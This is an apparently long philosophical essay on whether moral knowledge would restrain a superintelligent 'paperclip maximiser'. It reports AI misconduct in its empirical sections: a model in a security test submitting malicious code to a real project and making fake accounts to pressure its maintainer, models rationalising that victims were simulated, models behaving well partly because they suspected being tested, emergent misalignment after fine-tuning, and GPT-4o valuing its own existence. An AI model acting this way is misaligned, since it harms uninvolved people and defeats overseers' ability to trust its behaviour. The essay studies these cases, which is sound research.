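Dung thinks the argument would fail even if realism and a strong, unconditional internalism were both true. He first distinguishes abilities from goals. Understanding morality is an ability, while the orthogonality thesis concerns only what a superintelligence ultimately wants, however well it understands morality. Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, similarly lists moral reasoning and the intention to do what is right as separate capacities that an AI would need to have an ethics of its own.

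Dung suggests that an AI's ultimate goals may be like our most basic drives, such as wanting to breathe, which nobody reasons their way out of. This is his answer to the argument that an AI could change its ultimate goals after reflection because people sometimes do. He adds that today's AI systems mostly learn by reinforcement, in which designers choose a reward and the system becomes skilled at obtaining it. Some systems trained on video games have learned to move in circles forever because a flaw in the scoring rewards it, and their skill did not make the goal more sensible. Dung leaves open whether just any reward could produce the wide-ranging abilities of a superintelligence.

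So far, Dung has assumed that something can motivate an AI only if it serves a goal the AI already has. Internalists who think moral beliefs can create new motives reject this assumption, so he needs a separate answer to them, which relies on the idea of an amoralist.

An amoralist understands moral claims well but is not moved by them. She might be a moral philosopher who writes excellent papers and gives her friends wise advice but never feels any inclination to follow it. Strong internalists can accept that she could exist and deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be wrong. R. M. Hare thought that such people use moral words as if in inverted commas, so that "wrong" means roughly "what other people call wrong". Others think she hasn't mastered the concept of wrongness.

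Dung considers an AI that announces that killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows for such an AI and implies only that it was not making a sincere moral judgement, which Dung says "is not comforting".

Björklund and colleagues report an analogy from the philosopher Jon Tresan. Necessarily, every planet orbits a star, but only because we don't call something a planet unless it does. This gives us no reason to predict that a large ball of rock drifting through space will soon start orbiting a star. If "moral judgement" works like "planet", internalism likewise gives us no reason to predict that an AI will acquire a motive once it has read enough ethics. Tresan thinks that a belief can count as a moral judgement if beliefs like it go with motivation in the believer's community. An AI that belonged to our community could then genuinely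 judge killing wrong without being at all motivated to refrain from it.

Some internalists hold that moral beliefs motivate by their nature, not merely because we reserve the name "moral belief" for states that motivate. If they are right, the open question is whether a superintelligence would have moral beliefs at all, rather than whether those beliefs would motivate it. It might instead have states that don't motivate it but serve just as well for predicting and advising people.

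Accepting strong internalism need not change the overall probability. The earlier illustration gave a probability of 0.8 that the AI knows the moral truth and 0.4 that it is moved if it knows, so the probability of both was 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. If the person who chose these numbers comes to accept strong internalism, her 0.4 rises to 1, because on that view anyone who knows the moral truth is moved by it. But her 0.8 included cases in which the AI had only an amoralist's understanding, which she no longer counts as knowledge. Unless she has also learned something about how AIs will behave, she should lower the 0.8 to 0.32, which leaves the product the same.

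### What an unmoved AI might be missing

A realist might say she *has* learned something. If an unmoved AI doesn't really know that killing is wrong, then decent people understand something it does not, which would be surprising in a superintelligence. Dung holds that the reason amoralists fail to make moral judgements is independent of their intelligence, and the realist can dispute this.

Externalists credit the amoralist with understanding because she applies moral words to the right things, but Bromwich argues that this isn't enough. She borrows an example from the philosopher Tyler Burge about a man she calls Albert. He can pick out sofas as reliably as anyone, but he has come to believe that they are works of art or religious objects, that most would collapse under any real weight, and that everyone else is deluded about their purpose. Albert can identify sofas without understanding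 what a sofa is. By analogy, an AI might correctly classify every possible act as right or wrong without understanding wrongness.

Albert has a false theory, which shows in what he says, and a cleverer Albert would presumably drop it. But the unmoved AI need not have one. It could agree with everything that thoughtful people say about wrongness, including that wrongness is a reason not to act. Bromwich acknowledges this difference and uses Albert only to show that someone can use a term correctly without understanding it. This is a fair defence of internalism, but it doesn't identify what further fact the AI has missed. If the AI lacks only the motive, then saying that it lacks understanding just means that it lacks the motive, and more intelligence would not obviously supply it.

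McDowell (1979), in *Virtue and Reason*, gives a fuller account of what is missing. He thinks that a kind person has a reliable sensitivity, rather like a perceptual capacity, to what situations require of her. When she sees that someone's feelings call for gentleness, that is her whole reason for being gentle. If she also needed some other incentive, such as a good reputation, her act would not be kind. McDowell concludes that what she sees is enough to explain what she does, and so virtue is a kind of knowledge.

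McDowell rejects the obvious objection that a callous person might see exactly what a virtuous person sees and not act on it. Following Aristotle, he allows that someone who acts badly may *in a way* see the same thing, but says that a desire to do otherwise clouds his appreciation of it. He also holds that the virtuous person doesn't weigh the considerations on each side. When a situation calls for courage, her view of it "silences" the danger, so that here and now the danger is no reason to leave at all, rather than a reason outweighed by the reasons for staying.

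On McDowell's view, an AI that saw the killing of eight billion people as a virtuous person sees it would not count the paperclips it could make as a reason to do it. It would be moved to refrain, and its desire for paperclips could not outweigh that motive. But McDowell's account of failure also fits the paperclip maximiser well, because a single overwhelming desire is the sort of thing that clouds an agent's view of a situation. He describes this moral sensitivity as something people try to instil in one another through moral education. That gives us reason to care about how engineers train an AI, but not to expect the sensitivity to come with intelligence.

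*Categorical Moral Requirements* (Bakhurst, 2022) defends McDowell's claim that moral reasons do not depend on an agent's desires, and argues that ordinary moral reasons need no grounding in pure practical reason. If Bakhurst is right, a paperclip maximiser has reason to spare people regardless of what it wants, but it may be impossible to convince it of this using only premises that any reasoner must accept.

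For McDowell, the AI's blindness would be a failure to see something real, so even a superintelligence would know less than a kind child in one respect. In practice, it matters more whether this blindness would make the AI worse at prediction and planning, since those abilities would let it overpower people.

McDowell gives a reason to think that judging an act wrong might move an agent to refrain. He argues that nobody can reduce a mature moral outlook to a set of rules, because however careful the rules are, following them mechanically will seem wrong in some cases. Perhaps, then, an outsider who didn't share the outlook could never predict where it would lead, and an AI without virtue would keep misjudging virtuous people. But a mind can learn to predict something from examples without having rules for it. Confidence tricksters often know very well what a kind person will notice and how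 she will respond, and they use this to exploit her. McDowell could say, perhaps rightly, that the trickster doesn't see quite what she sees, but the trickster still understands her well enough to steal her savings. An AI could likewise understand all of humanity well enough to exploit it without sharing its moral outlook.

The realist can therefore say that an unmoved AI lacks moral knowledge in an important sense. She will find it much harder to show that a machine capable of killing everyone must have this knowledge. She could define "superintelligence" to include it, but then the worry would be about an equally powerful machine without that knowledge.

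### How strong the motive would be

Suppose that internalism is true and that the AI sincerely judges genocide to be wrong, so it has some motive not to commit it. Unless McDowell is right about silencing, that motive still has to compete with the AI's desire for paperclips. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that theories of moral motivation generally take no position on exactly how strong such motivation is. An AI could be certain that genocide is terribly wrong and still be only slightly reluctant to commit it. Nick Zangwill, as summarised by Björklund and colleagues, treats cases of weakened motivation as evidence against the idea that people are moved in proportion to how firmly they hold a moral belief.

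We can measure the reluctance by how many paperclips the AI would give up to avoid killing someone. Suppose it would give up a trillion paperclips per person, which for 8 billion people comes to

8 × 10<sup>9</sup> × 10<sup>12</sup> = 8 × 10<sup>21</sup> paperclips.

The iron in the Earth would make about 2 × 10<sup>27</sup> one-gram paperclips. The desire for paperclips is then 250,000 times as strong as the motive against genocide, so the AI takes the planet apart. To save people, the motive would have to be worth 2.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips per person.

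This AI would seem to have a conscience in any test with lower stakes. An adult's body contains about four grams of iron, enough for about four paperclips, but the AI would never kill anyone for four paperclips, or even for a billion. Its makers might watch it refuse many such trades and reasonably conclude that its moral judgements influenced what it did. They would be right, but the AI would still kill them if enough paperclips were at stake.

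Whether the AI refrains depends on what exactly it wants as well as on how strong its moral motive is. Suppose it cared instead about the *proportion* of all the matter within its reach that it turned into paperclips. If it could travel to other galaxies, it would give up less than a billionth of a billionth of that matter by leaving the Earth alone. Even a faint reluctance to kill might then be enough to make it spare people, provided that they posed no threat to the rest of its plans. We can't infer from internalism which kind of desire an AI would have.

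Under conditional internalism, the AI might also have no moral motive at all, because it might not meet the condition under which moral judgments motivate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that any plausible account must allow for someone who grasps a moral fact but has a lasting motivational makeup that impedes or defeats its influence. A paperclip maximiser could fairly be described this way.

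### A decisive reason and no motive

Many moral realists are externalists, and for them the AI's position is quite simple. Wrongness gives every agent a reason not to exterminate humanity, whatever that agent wants. The reason is decisive, since the opposing considerations, such as the number of paperclips to gain, don't come close to outweighing it. To act on it, though, the AI would also need a desire that the reason engages, such as concern for people or a wish to do what is right, and we have assumed that it has no such desire. It could write down the reason, agree that it is decisive and carry on. (Bernard Williams denied that a consideration can be a reason for an agent whom it could not move, but on his view the AI would have no reason to stop in the first place.)

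An externalist can still call the AI wicked and, if she thinks that rational agents respond to decisive reasons, irrational as well, but neither criticism gives the AI a motive to refrain. The same problem arises for a form of internalism that Dung mentions and sets aside, on which a sincere moral judgement guarantees that the agent *has a reason* to act but not that it is motivated. That view could be true of every superintelligence and still not prevent any deaths.

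Writing in November 2026, Sekatskaya argues that recognising an obligation doesn't compel an agent to meet it, because a free agent can choose to do wrong. In her view, agents deserve praise or blame only because they can break moral rules. She nevertheless expects a genuine moral agent to follow objective values voluntarily, even against its designers' orders.

Her conclusion depends on what makes an agent genuinely moral. If a moral agent must be disposed to do what it recognises as right, she is correct by definition, but a superintelligence might not be such an agent. If a moral agent only has to be able to recognise what is right and choose freely, then by her own account it is free to choose the paperclips.

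## How people and current AI systems act on moral knowledge

Researchers can observe how closely conduct follows moral judgement in people and in existing AI systems, even though philosophers may never settle whether a complete amoralist is possible. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares give an example of each. They argue that reciting ethics lectures to a sociopath does no good if neither morality nor empathy motivates him. They also point out that ChatGPT seems to understand that people with psychosis should take their medication, yet it has talked some of them out of taking it. Psychologists have tested the comparison with sociopaths in some detail, and their results are more mixed than the example suggests.

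### Psychopathic offenders

In *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser tried to distinguish moral ignorance from indifference, which the Nuremberg intelligence tests could not do. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include callousness, manipulativeness and a lack of guilt and empathy. They gave 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 offenders without psychopathy and 35 healthy volunteers moral dilemmas in which harming one person would save several others. All three groups thought the harm less permissible when it required physical contact with the victim, and the psychopaths' pattern of answers matched the other two groups'.

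The study gives better evidence that psychopaths know right from wrong than that they don't care. Cima and her colleagues measured moral judgements and inferred the lack of caring from how psychopaths generally behave. The groups were also small. Comparing 14 psychopaths with 35 volunteers reliably detects only a large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a moderate difference in their judgements. However, a meta-analysis of a larger body of evidence by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld (2018) also found only small links between psychopathy and unusual moral judgement.

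Other researchers have asked people both what is acceptable in a dilemma and what they would do. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment* found that people with high levels of these traits differed from others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged acceptable. *Rational, emotional, or both?*, which reviews this work, adds that people high in psychopathy find moral conflicts less unpleasant than others do. This fits the idea that they judge normally but feel less pressure to act on their judgements. But the "choices" in such studies are answers about imaginary situations, so they don't directly show how people act.

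Psychopaths' moral understanding may not be intact either. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that the standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without responding to anyone's distress. The study found that psychopathy distorted judgements about frightening people but made little difference to judgements about physically hurting them.

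In another test, people separate moral offences, such as hitting someone, from breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Eyal Aharoni and colleagues gave a version of it to 109 prison inmates and told them that exactly half the items belonged in each category. Psychopathy as a whole did not predict worse performance, though its emotional component did. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variance in the answers, and suggests this is because an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use moral words. A language model could presumably do this better than any inmate, so passing such a test would be weak evidence of understanding.

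It also matters whether psychopaths report their own standards or, like Hare's amoralists, other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study in which researchers asked some participants whether they personally found an act acceptable and others whether society would. If psychopathy affected only people's grasp of social standards, it should have made the same difference to both sets of answers. The results suggested that people high in psychopathy differ from others both in what they think society accepts and in what they accept themselves.

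These studies show that psychopaths can have a fairly good grasp of moral rules and still behave very badly. But they make it hard to use psychopaths as proof that someone can fully understand morality and be wholly unmoved by it. Psychopaths are also only loosely comparable to a paperclip maximiser, because they are often impulsive. Some may be slightly reluctant to hurt people but unable to stop themselves, whereas the machine would be following a plan.

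### Ethics professors

If moral knowledge exists, professional ethicists should have more of it than most people. Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust have spent years studying whether ethicists also behave better. *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (Schwitzgebel and Rust, 2011) describes several possibilities. One, which they call the "booster view", is that moral reflection uncovers moral truths and improves conduct. Another is that it uncovers moral truths but doesn't change what people do. A third is that it mainly helps people justify what they were going to do anyway.

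Of 980 professors in five American states who were sent a survey in early 2009, 573 replied: 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects. They rated various acts on a nine-point scale from very morally bad to very morally good, and then answered questions about their own behaviour. The groups disagreed most about eating the meat of mammals.

| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
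|---|---|---|---|
| Rated regularly eating mammal meat as bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Reported eating it at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Reported never eating it | 27% | 20% | 13% |
| Meals with mammal meat per week (average) | 4.1 | 4.6 | 5.3 |
| Rated donating blood as good | 84% | 80% | 72% |
| Reported donating in 2008 or 2009, if eligible | 13% | 14% | 10% |

Ethicists were three times as likely as professors in other subjects to call eating meat bad, but 37 per cent of them said they had eaten it the night before, compared with 45 per cent of the other professors. That difference could be due to chance. Ethicists were more likely to say they were strict vegetarians, but Schwitzgebel and Rust trust the question about the last meal more, because people who said they rarely ate meat reported eating it the previous evening suspiciously often.

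Schwitzgebel and Rust compared what ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields said about answering students' emails with what they did. More than 80 per cent of each group said it was bad not to answer consistently. The researchers then sent each professor up to three emails that seemed to come from students. Among the professors who received all three, ethicists answered an average of 1.9, other philosophers 1.8 and professors in other fields 1.9. In *The Behavior of Ethicists*, Schwitzgebel and Rust conclude that ethicists' behaviour is on average indistinguishable from that of other professors.

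Figures on eating meat suggest that moral judgement has some effect on behaviour. Among ethicists who rated eating meat as bad, 27 per cent had eaten it at their last evening meal, compared with 52 per cent of ethicists who did not rate it as bad. For professors outside philosophy, the figures were 23 and 51 per cent. None of the twelve respondents who gave eating meat the worst possible rating had eaten it the night before.

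We can work out what to expect if the ethicists' judgements had gone with their behaviour exactly as the non-philosophers' did. With 60 per cent of ethicists rating meat-eating as bad, the share who had eaten meat would be

0.60 × 23% + 0.40 × 51% ≈ 34%.

The actual figure was 37 per cent, so the survey is compatible with moral judgements influencing ethicists' behaviour about as much as anyone else's. It can't show that moral judgements influence behaviour at all, because people's habits and tastes might instead shape their judgements. For example, someone who already dislikes beef may find it easier to condemn eating it, since they would give up nothing they enjoy.

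The figures are clearer evidence against the idea that moral judgement always prevails. About 16 per cent of all the ethicists thought eating meat was bad and had eaten it the previous evening. Many of them probably thought it only slightly bad, since the ethicists' average rating was 4, just below the neutral 5. Judgements about genocide are far more severe, and people may act on severe judgements more reliably. But nearly all of these professors presumably also cared somewhat about animals or wanted to be good, while the paperclip maximiser has no such desires to reinforce its moral judgement.

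### An attack on a real software project

Existing AI systems are not paperclip maximisers either. They learned from human writing, and their developers trained them further to behave well. If such a system refrains from harming people, its training may be the reason, so its restraint cannot show that moral knowledge influenced it. But when a system behaves badly despite this training, that can show that moral knowledge sometimes fails to prevent bad conduct.

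The most closely studied case comes from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. In a July 2026 test, it asked Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, to retrieve protected data from a simulated computer network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately left internet access on, and that the safeguards used in Anthropic's generally released models were off. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The institute's summary, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), reports that no real-world harm resulted.

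During the attack, Mythos 5 had described the people it was targeting as simulated, so it might have been making an honest mistake. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by replaying the episode offline. They stopped the model just before the attack, took its summary of its work so far, and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In some replays they let the model continue, and in others they asked it whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the exercise.

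After about four additions, Mythos 5 more often than not answered that attacking would be harmful and out of scope. Yet even with all 16 additions, which gave evidence about a real victim, it attacked in every replay the researchers observed. When they added a section that explicitly told the model not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 replays. This is worrying, but Mythos 5 seems to have responded much more to the explicit instruction than to the evidence about the victim.

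The questions and the attacks took place in separate runs, so the replays do not quite show what moral philosophers call weakness of will, in which a model would judge the attack wrong and then carry it out. A model that answers correctly when asked may never consider the question while working. Across the models tested, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about harm to real people in only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs in which a model attacked.

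When Mythos 5 did consider the matter, it often argued that the concern did not apply. For example, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but human programmers who use such assistants keep the same kind of file. The researchers listed 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", which resembles the third possibility that Schwitzgebel and Rust described for professors.

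An internalist can easily account for all this. If the model never judged during the attack that it was harming anyone, it had no such judgement to motivate it. Its bad arguments may even be a sign of some moral motive, since an agent that did not mind harming people would not need to persuade itself that they weren't real. But the model may also have learned in training to give respectable reasons for what it does. McDowell could likewise say that the model's drive to finish the task clouded its view of the people it was attacking.

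The case does much more damage to the hope that moral knowledge will protect people in practice. The argument for restraint depends on the AI applying its moral knowledge when it acts, and Mythos 5 apparently failed to do so on a long, difficult task. A superintelligence might be better at noticing such lapses, but it would also be better at making excuses.

Six of the seven models in the comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of this gap between what the models said and did depends partly on the question, and it was clear in just three models when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic found a larger difference between models when it replayed the episode from one point. Mythos 5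 began the attack in 83 per cent of the replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models.

Newer Anthropic models did better, and the most recent one in the comparison, Opus 5.5, never attacked. But it also reasoned more often that its alignment might be being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues found that this suspicion generally led models not to attack, so they think it may explain part of the improvement. A model that behaves well because it suspects someone is watching is not restrained by the wrongness of the act, and a superintelligence with nothing to fear from observers would not have that reason to hold back.

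### Narrow training and broad character

Training a model on a narrow task can also change its moral outlook on unrelated subjects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. In these 6,000 examples, an assistant answered requests for programming help with insecure code and did not warn the user. None of the examples concerned ethics or the future of humanity. Yet when asked about other subjects, the fine-tuned model sometimes said that AIs should enslave humans, expressed a wish to rule, or gave dangerous advice. On eight selected questions, about 20 per cent of its answers were misaligned, while the original model gave no such answers.

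In a control experiment, a model trained on equally insecure code did not become broadly misaligned when the user in the examples had asked for the code for a computer security class. The harm seems to have come from what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions rather than from the code itself. Edward Turner and colleagues later produced broad misalignment by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, with up to 40 per cent of answers misaligned. Miles Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found patterns inside the model that corresponded to a malicious character, and training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's earlier behaviour.

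Fine-tuning GPT-4o on six thousand pieces of bad code is very unlikely to have erased what it had learned about human morality from a huge amount of writing. The fine-tuned model presumably still knew that people condemn slavery, but this knowledge did not stop its character from changing. The result is less useful as an example of an amoralist, because the model's professed values changed along with its conduct, as an internalist would expect.

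Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, found the same effect in the other direction. They fine-tuned a small model, previously trained only to be helpful, on 1,000 examples. Half were safety examples of a single kind, either about harassment or about illegal acts, and the answers followed one of four written constitutions. Three constitutions each expressed a standard ethical theory, and the fourth made the AI subordinate to humans. Under all four, the model became safer across a wide range of requests, including kinds the researchers had carefully removed from its training.

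The models also came to endorse the matching ethical views. For example, those trained on examples from the consequentialist constitution agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about following moral rules whatever the results. This is evidence that a model's stated ethics and behaviour can match quite closely. However, the behaviour consisted of answers to single requests, while the mismatch in Mythos 5 appeared during a long task.

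Del Pinal and colleagues favour the explanation that a language model learns to simulate many characters from human writing, and later training selects one and refines it. If that is right, a saintly character and a murderous one can draw on the same knowledge of ethics, and training largely determines which of them acts on it. This gives little support to the idea that knowledge of ethics alone would reform a machine. But all these characters come from human writing, where people who profess good values are usually trying to live by them. A system that acquired its goals in some other way might act even less consistently with the values it professes.

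### The price of a human life

Researchers have also tried to measure how much models care about people. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues repeatedly asked models to choose between two outcomes, then calculated the values that would best explain the choices. Larger models chose more consistently, as if they ranked outcomes on a single scale. This ranking also partly predicted the largest models' answers to open-ended questions, in which they picked the highest-ranked outcome more than 60 per cent of the time.

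Some of the preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o appeared willing to trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own existence above the well-being of a middle-class American. These choices conflict with the principle that human lives have equal worth, which such models readily endorse when asked directly.

The ratio of ten to one is less solid than it sounds. To calculate exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues fitted curves on which the value of saving *N* people rises with the logarithm of *N*. In a simplified version, the value is *a* ln *N* + *b*, where *a* measures how much the model cares about numbers and *b* how much it favours a particular nationality. If two nationalities have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is

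e<sup>(difference in *b*) / *a*</sup>.

If the difference in *b* is 0.23 and *a* is 1, the model will trade about 1.26 lives from one country for one life from the other. If *a* is only 0.1, the same small difference in *b* produces a rate of about ten to one. A shocking exchange rate can therefore arise mainly because a model's preferences depend only weakly on how many people are involved.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell found in *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) that the values researchers attribute to language models are very sensitive to small changes in method, including how a question is laid out and whether the model may give a neutral answer. Someone who has to choose between two strangers will pick one, but this doesn't mean she would sacrifice ten people like the one she didn't pick to save the one she did.

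If the exchange rates are partly artefacts, they are poor evidence that GPT-4o would act against people of any nationality. If they are accurate, GPT-4o values people unequally but still prefers that more of them survive. It could have acquired that preference from human writing or from its later training, neither of which the paperclip maximiser has.

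## Accounts on which reasons and values depend on desires

David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a chapter of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), argued that a person who would sooner see the whole world destroyed than suffer a scratched finger need not be going against reason. He thought that a desire, like thirst, doesn't represent the world, so it can't be false. On his view, a desire is unreasonable only when it rests on a false belief or leads us to choose means that won't work. The person in Hume's example makes neither mistake, and neither does an AI that wants only paperclips and correctly concludes that it could make a great many from the Earth's iron.

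Arguments about AI often run together four claims that owe something to Hume:

- Beliefs alone never move anyone to act, because action also needs a desire. Philosophers call this the Humean theory of motivation.
- What an agent has reason to do depends on what that agent desires.
- Things have value only because someone desires them, or would desire them in suitable conditions.
- Moral claims concern which desires people have reason to promote in one another.

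Someone can accept any one of these and reject the rest, and they have different consequences for an AI that starts with no humane desires.

### What moves an agent

Hume gives the example of a merchant adding up his accounts. The merchant learns from the sum how much he owes, but this affects what he does only because he wants to settle the debt. Reasoning about causes works the same way. Hume thinks that learning that one thing causes another can't concern us if we care about neither.

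A paperclip maximiser might learn that its mining will kill everyone and that killing everyone is wrong. On the Humean theory of motivation, these discoveries would not motivate it to stop unless it wanted people to live or wanted to avoid doing wrong. The theory therefore contradicts the premise that moral knowledge would motivate the AI whatever it desired before. The theory still allows the AI to have a reason to stop, and many externalists who accept it think that the AI has a decisive reason to spare us.

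Hume also explains why people think that reason alone moves them. Some desires, such as benevolence and kindness to children, are so calm that we hardly feel them, and we mistake their influence for that of reason. A woman who thinks over a cruel but profitable plan and rejects it may believe that her reasoning stopped her, when it only helped her see that the plan conflicted with a desire she already had. If Hume is right, our own experience of moral reflection is poor evidence of how a mind without such desires would act. He counts a general desire for good as such among the calm desires. An AI with that desire might well act on what it learned about ethics, but someone would have had to give it the desire.

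### What an agent has reason to do

The idea that reasons depend on desires is natural in simple cases. Mark Schroeder (2007), in *Weighting for a Plausible Humean Theory of Reasons*, describes a party where there will be dancing. Ronnie loves to dance and Bradley can't stand it, so the dancing is a reason for Ronnie to go and a reason for Bradley to stay away. Their reasons differ because they want different things. Humeans about reasons think that all reasons ultimately depend on desires in this way.

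Bernard Williams defends a broad version of the idea in *Internal and external reasons* (1979). He holds, roughly, that someone has a reason to do something only if she could become motivated to do it by deliberating soundly from her existing motives. These include loyalties, projects and patterns of emotion as well as ordinary desires. She can be wrong about her reasons. For example, a man who wants a gin and tonic has no reason to drink the petrol in front of him, even if he believes it is gin. Deliberation can also change what someone wants, since vividly imagining a plan may destroy her desire to carry it out.

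Williams contrasts such internal reasons with external ones, which an agent would have whatever her motives. In a story by Henry James, Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers, but Owen hates everything about military life. Williams argues that for Owen to discover that the family tradition was a reason for him to join, he would have to acquire a new motive by deliberating correctly. A stirring speech could change his mind without showing him any reason. But Owen has no motive from which that deliberation could start. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent, or a misleading way of saying something else.

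If this is right, a paperclip maximiser has no reason to spare us for our own sake, though it might have a reason to spare people who were useful to it. It could imagine eight billion deaths in perfect detail, but it has no sympathy that imagining them could arouse. Williams deliberately leaves the limits of deliberation vague, and thinks there is no sharp boundary between reasoning and conversion. An AI that had picked up scattered human concerns from its training might therefore have more reason to spare us than its makers realised. The paperclip maximiser has no such concerns. Its makers could retrain it to care about people, but that would give it a new reason, much as a stirring speech might give Owen one.

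A realist can deny that agents have only the reasons they could reach from their existing motives. Someone who learns to love music in middle age may think she had been missing something, even though nothing she wanted before would have led her to it. Williams could agree that she had been missing something but deny that she had been irrational. That seems fair, but the realist must then show why indifference to human life is a failure of reason when indifference to music is not.

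Sharon Street, whose evolutionary argument against realism came up earlier, thinks an agent's reasons are whatever follows from that agent's own values, given the facts. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined an "ideally coherent Caligula", a version of the Roman emperor who values torturing people for fun above everything else and never contradicts himself or miscalculates. Street accepts that this Caligula would have conclusive reason to torture people.

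Many philosophers think any theory with this result must be false. Street replies that hardly any human could meet the conditions. The real Caligula presumably had other values that his cruelty undermined, and he surely held false beliefs. She also thinks the result seems less shocking once we picture in detail how alien a perfectly coherent torturer would be. Even if he has reason to torture people, the rest of us still have excellent reasons to stop him.

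Her point that people are rarely so coherent is a good answer about people, but it isn't reassuring about machines. A paperclip maximiser with one final goal has no other values for its plans to undermine, and if it were superintelligent, it would make few mistakes. It would therefore be much closer to Gibbard's character than any real emperor would be.

### Whether wanting paperclips is a reason to spare people

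Schroeder thinks a desire-based account can allow for reasons that everyone has. If torturing children is wrong, for example, everyone seems to have a reason not to do it, including people who care nothing for morality or for anyone else's pain. Most Humeans either deny that such universal reasons exist or try to find a desire that every agent must have. Schroeder instead suggests, as McPherson explains in *Hypotheticalism*, that different desires could give different agents the same reason.

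One of Schroeder's examples is Susan, who wants coffee and also wants to talk about an idea she has had. Philosophers gather where there is coffee, so both desires make the coffee in the lounge a reason for her to go there. She would still have this reason if she lost one of the two desires. Schroeder proposes that moral reasons might work the same way, except that almost any desire would be enough to supply them.

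On this proposal, even a tiny increase in the chance of getting what one wants can generate a reason to act. Schroeder gives the example of a driver who wants to be home by six and can take either of two equally beautiful routes. One is certain to make her late, and the other gives her a one per cent chance of being on time. Her desire surely gives her some reason to prefer the second. Schroeder thinks it is not incredible that behaving morally helps nearly every desire at least that much.

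On this account, an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible could have a reason against genocide. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that some human engineer would think of a way to make more paperclips that the AI would otherwise miss. Killing everyone would eliminate that chance, so the fact that an act would kill everyone helps to explain why refraining from it would serve the AI's desire. That fact could therefore be a reason for the AI to refrain.

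The difficulty is that killing people might serve the desire far better. Suppose that killing everyone and taking the iron would raise the AI's chance of reaching some target by 9 percentage points. Let the chance of help from an engineer be worth 0.0001 points, or one in a million. If reasons weigh in proportion to how much they serve a desire, the reason to kill is

9 / 0.0001 = 90,000

times as weighty as the reason to spare.

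Schroeder rejects this way of weighing reasons, which he calls Proportionalism. He thinks a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, so a reason only weakly connected to an agent's desires could still be very strong. If he is right, an AI that treated the deaths of eight billion people as a minor drawback might be weighing its reasons wrongly.

In *Humean agent-neutral reasons?* (2009), Daan Evers argues that Schroeder shows neither that everyone has moral reasons nor that those reasons are weighty. One of his objections seems especially damaging in the case of genocide. In *Slaves of the Passions*, Schroeder says that an act serves a desire if it makes the desired outcome more likely than doing nothing would. Evers asks what "doing nothing" means. If it means sitting still, nobody could ever have a reason to sit still, because sitting still can't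 make an outcome more likely than sitting still would. Morality mainly requires the paperclip maximiser to leave people alone, which looks much like doing nothing. If that is the baseline, leaving them alone can't serve any desire, and the AI has no reason to do it.

Schroeder could perhaps choose another baseline, but Evers also points out that many philosophers would object to any moral reason that depended on how useful an act was to the agent. For example, an AI that spared people because one of them might improve its factories would not understand why killing them is wrong.

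Suppose Schroeder can answer all this. *Précis of Slaves of the Passions* (Schroeder 2010) describes the aim of Schroeder's book as a "possibility proof" that one can defend both a Humean theory of reasons and a form of moral realism. If he succeeded, the paperclip maximiser would be acting against its weightiest reasons. But only its desire for paperclips would move the AI, and that desire would favour killing us. So a theory that ties every reason to a desire can still allow an agent to ignore its strongest reason.

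### What makes survival valuable

On most theories that make value depend on desire, our worth does not depend on what the AI happens to want. In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, Parfit describes desire-fulfilment theories, on which the best thing for someone is whatever would best fulfil her desires throughout her life. Nearly everyone wants to go on living and wants other people to live too, so on these theories extermination is terrible for its victims, even if the killer wants only paperclips.

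It is harder to move from what is good for each victim to what is good overall. The obvious method is to add up all the fulfilled desires, weighted by their strength, but then the AI's desires count too. Suppose it made 80 billion copies of itself, each of which wanted the iron as strongly as a person wants to live. They would outnumber us ten to one, and the total would favour killing everyone. A defender of the theory could refuse to count desires that an agent creates to tip the total in its favour, but would then need a principle that excluded the copies' desires without also excluding those of children, whose parents created them and taught them much of what they want.

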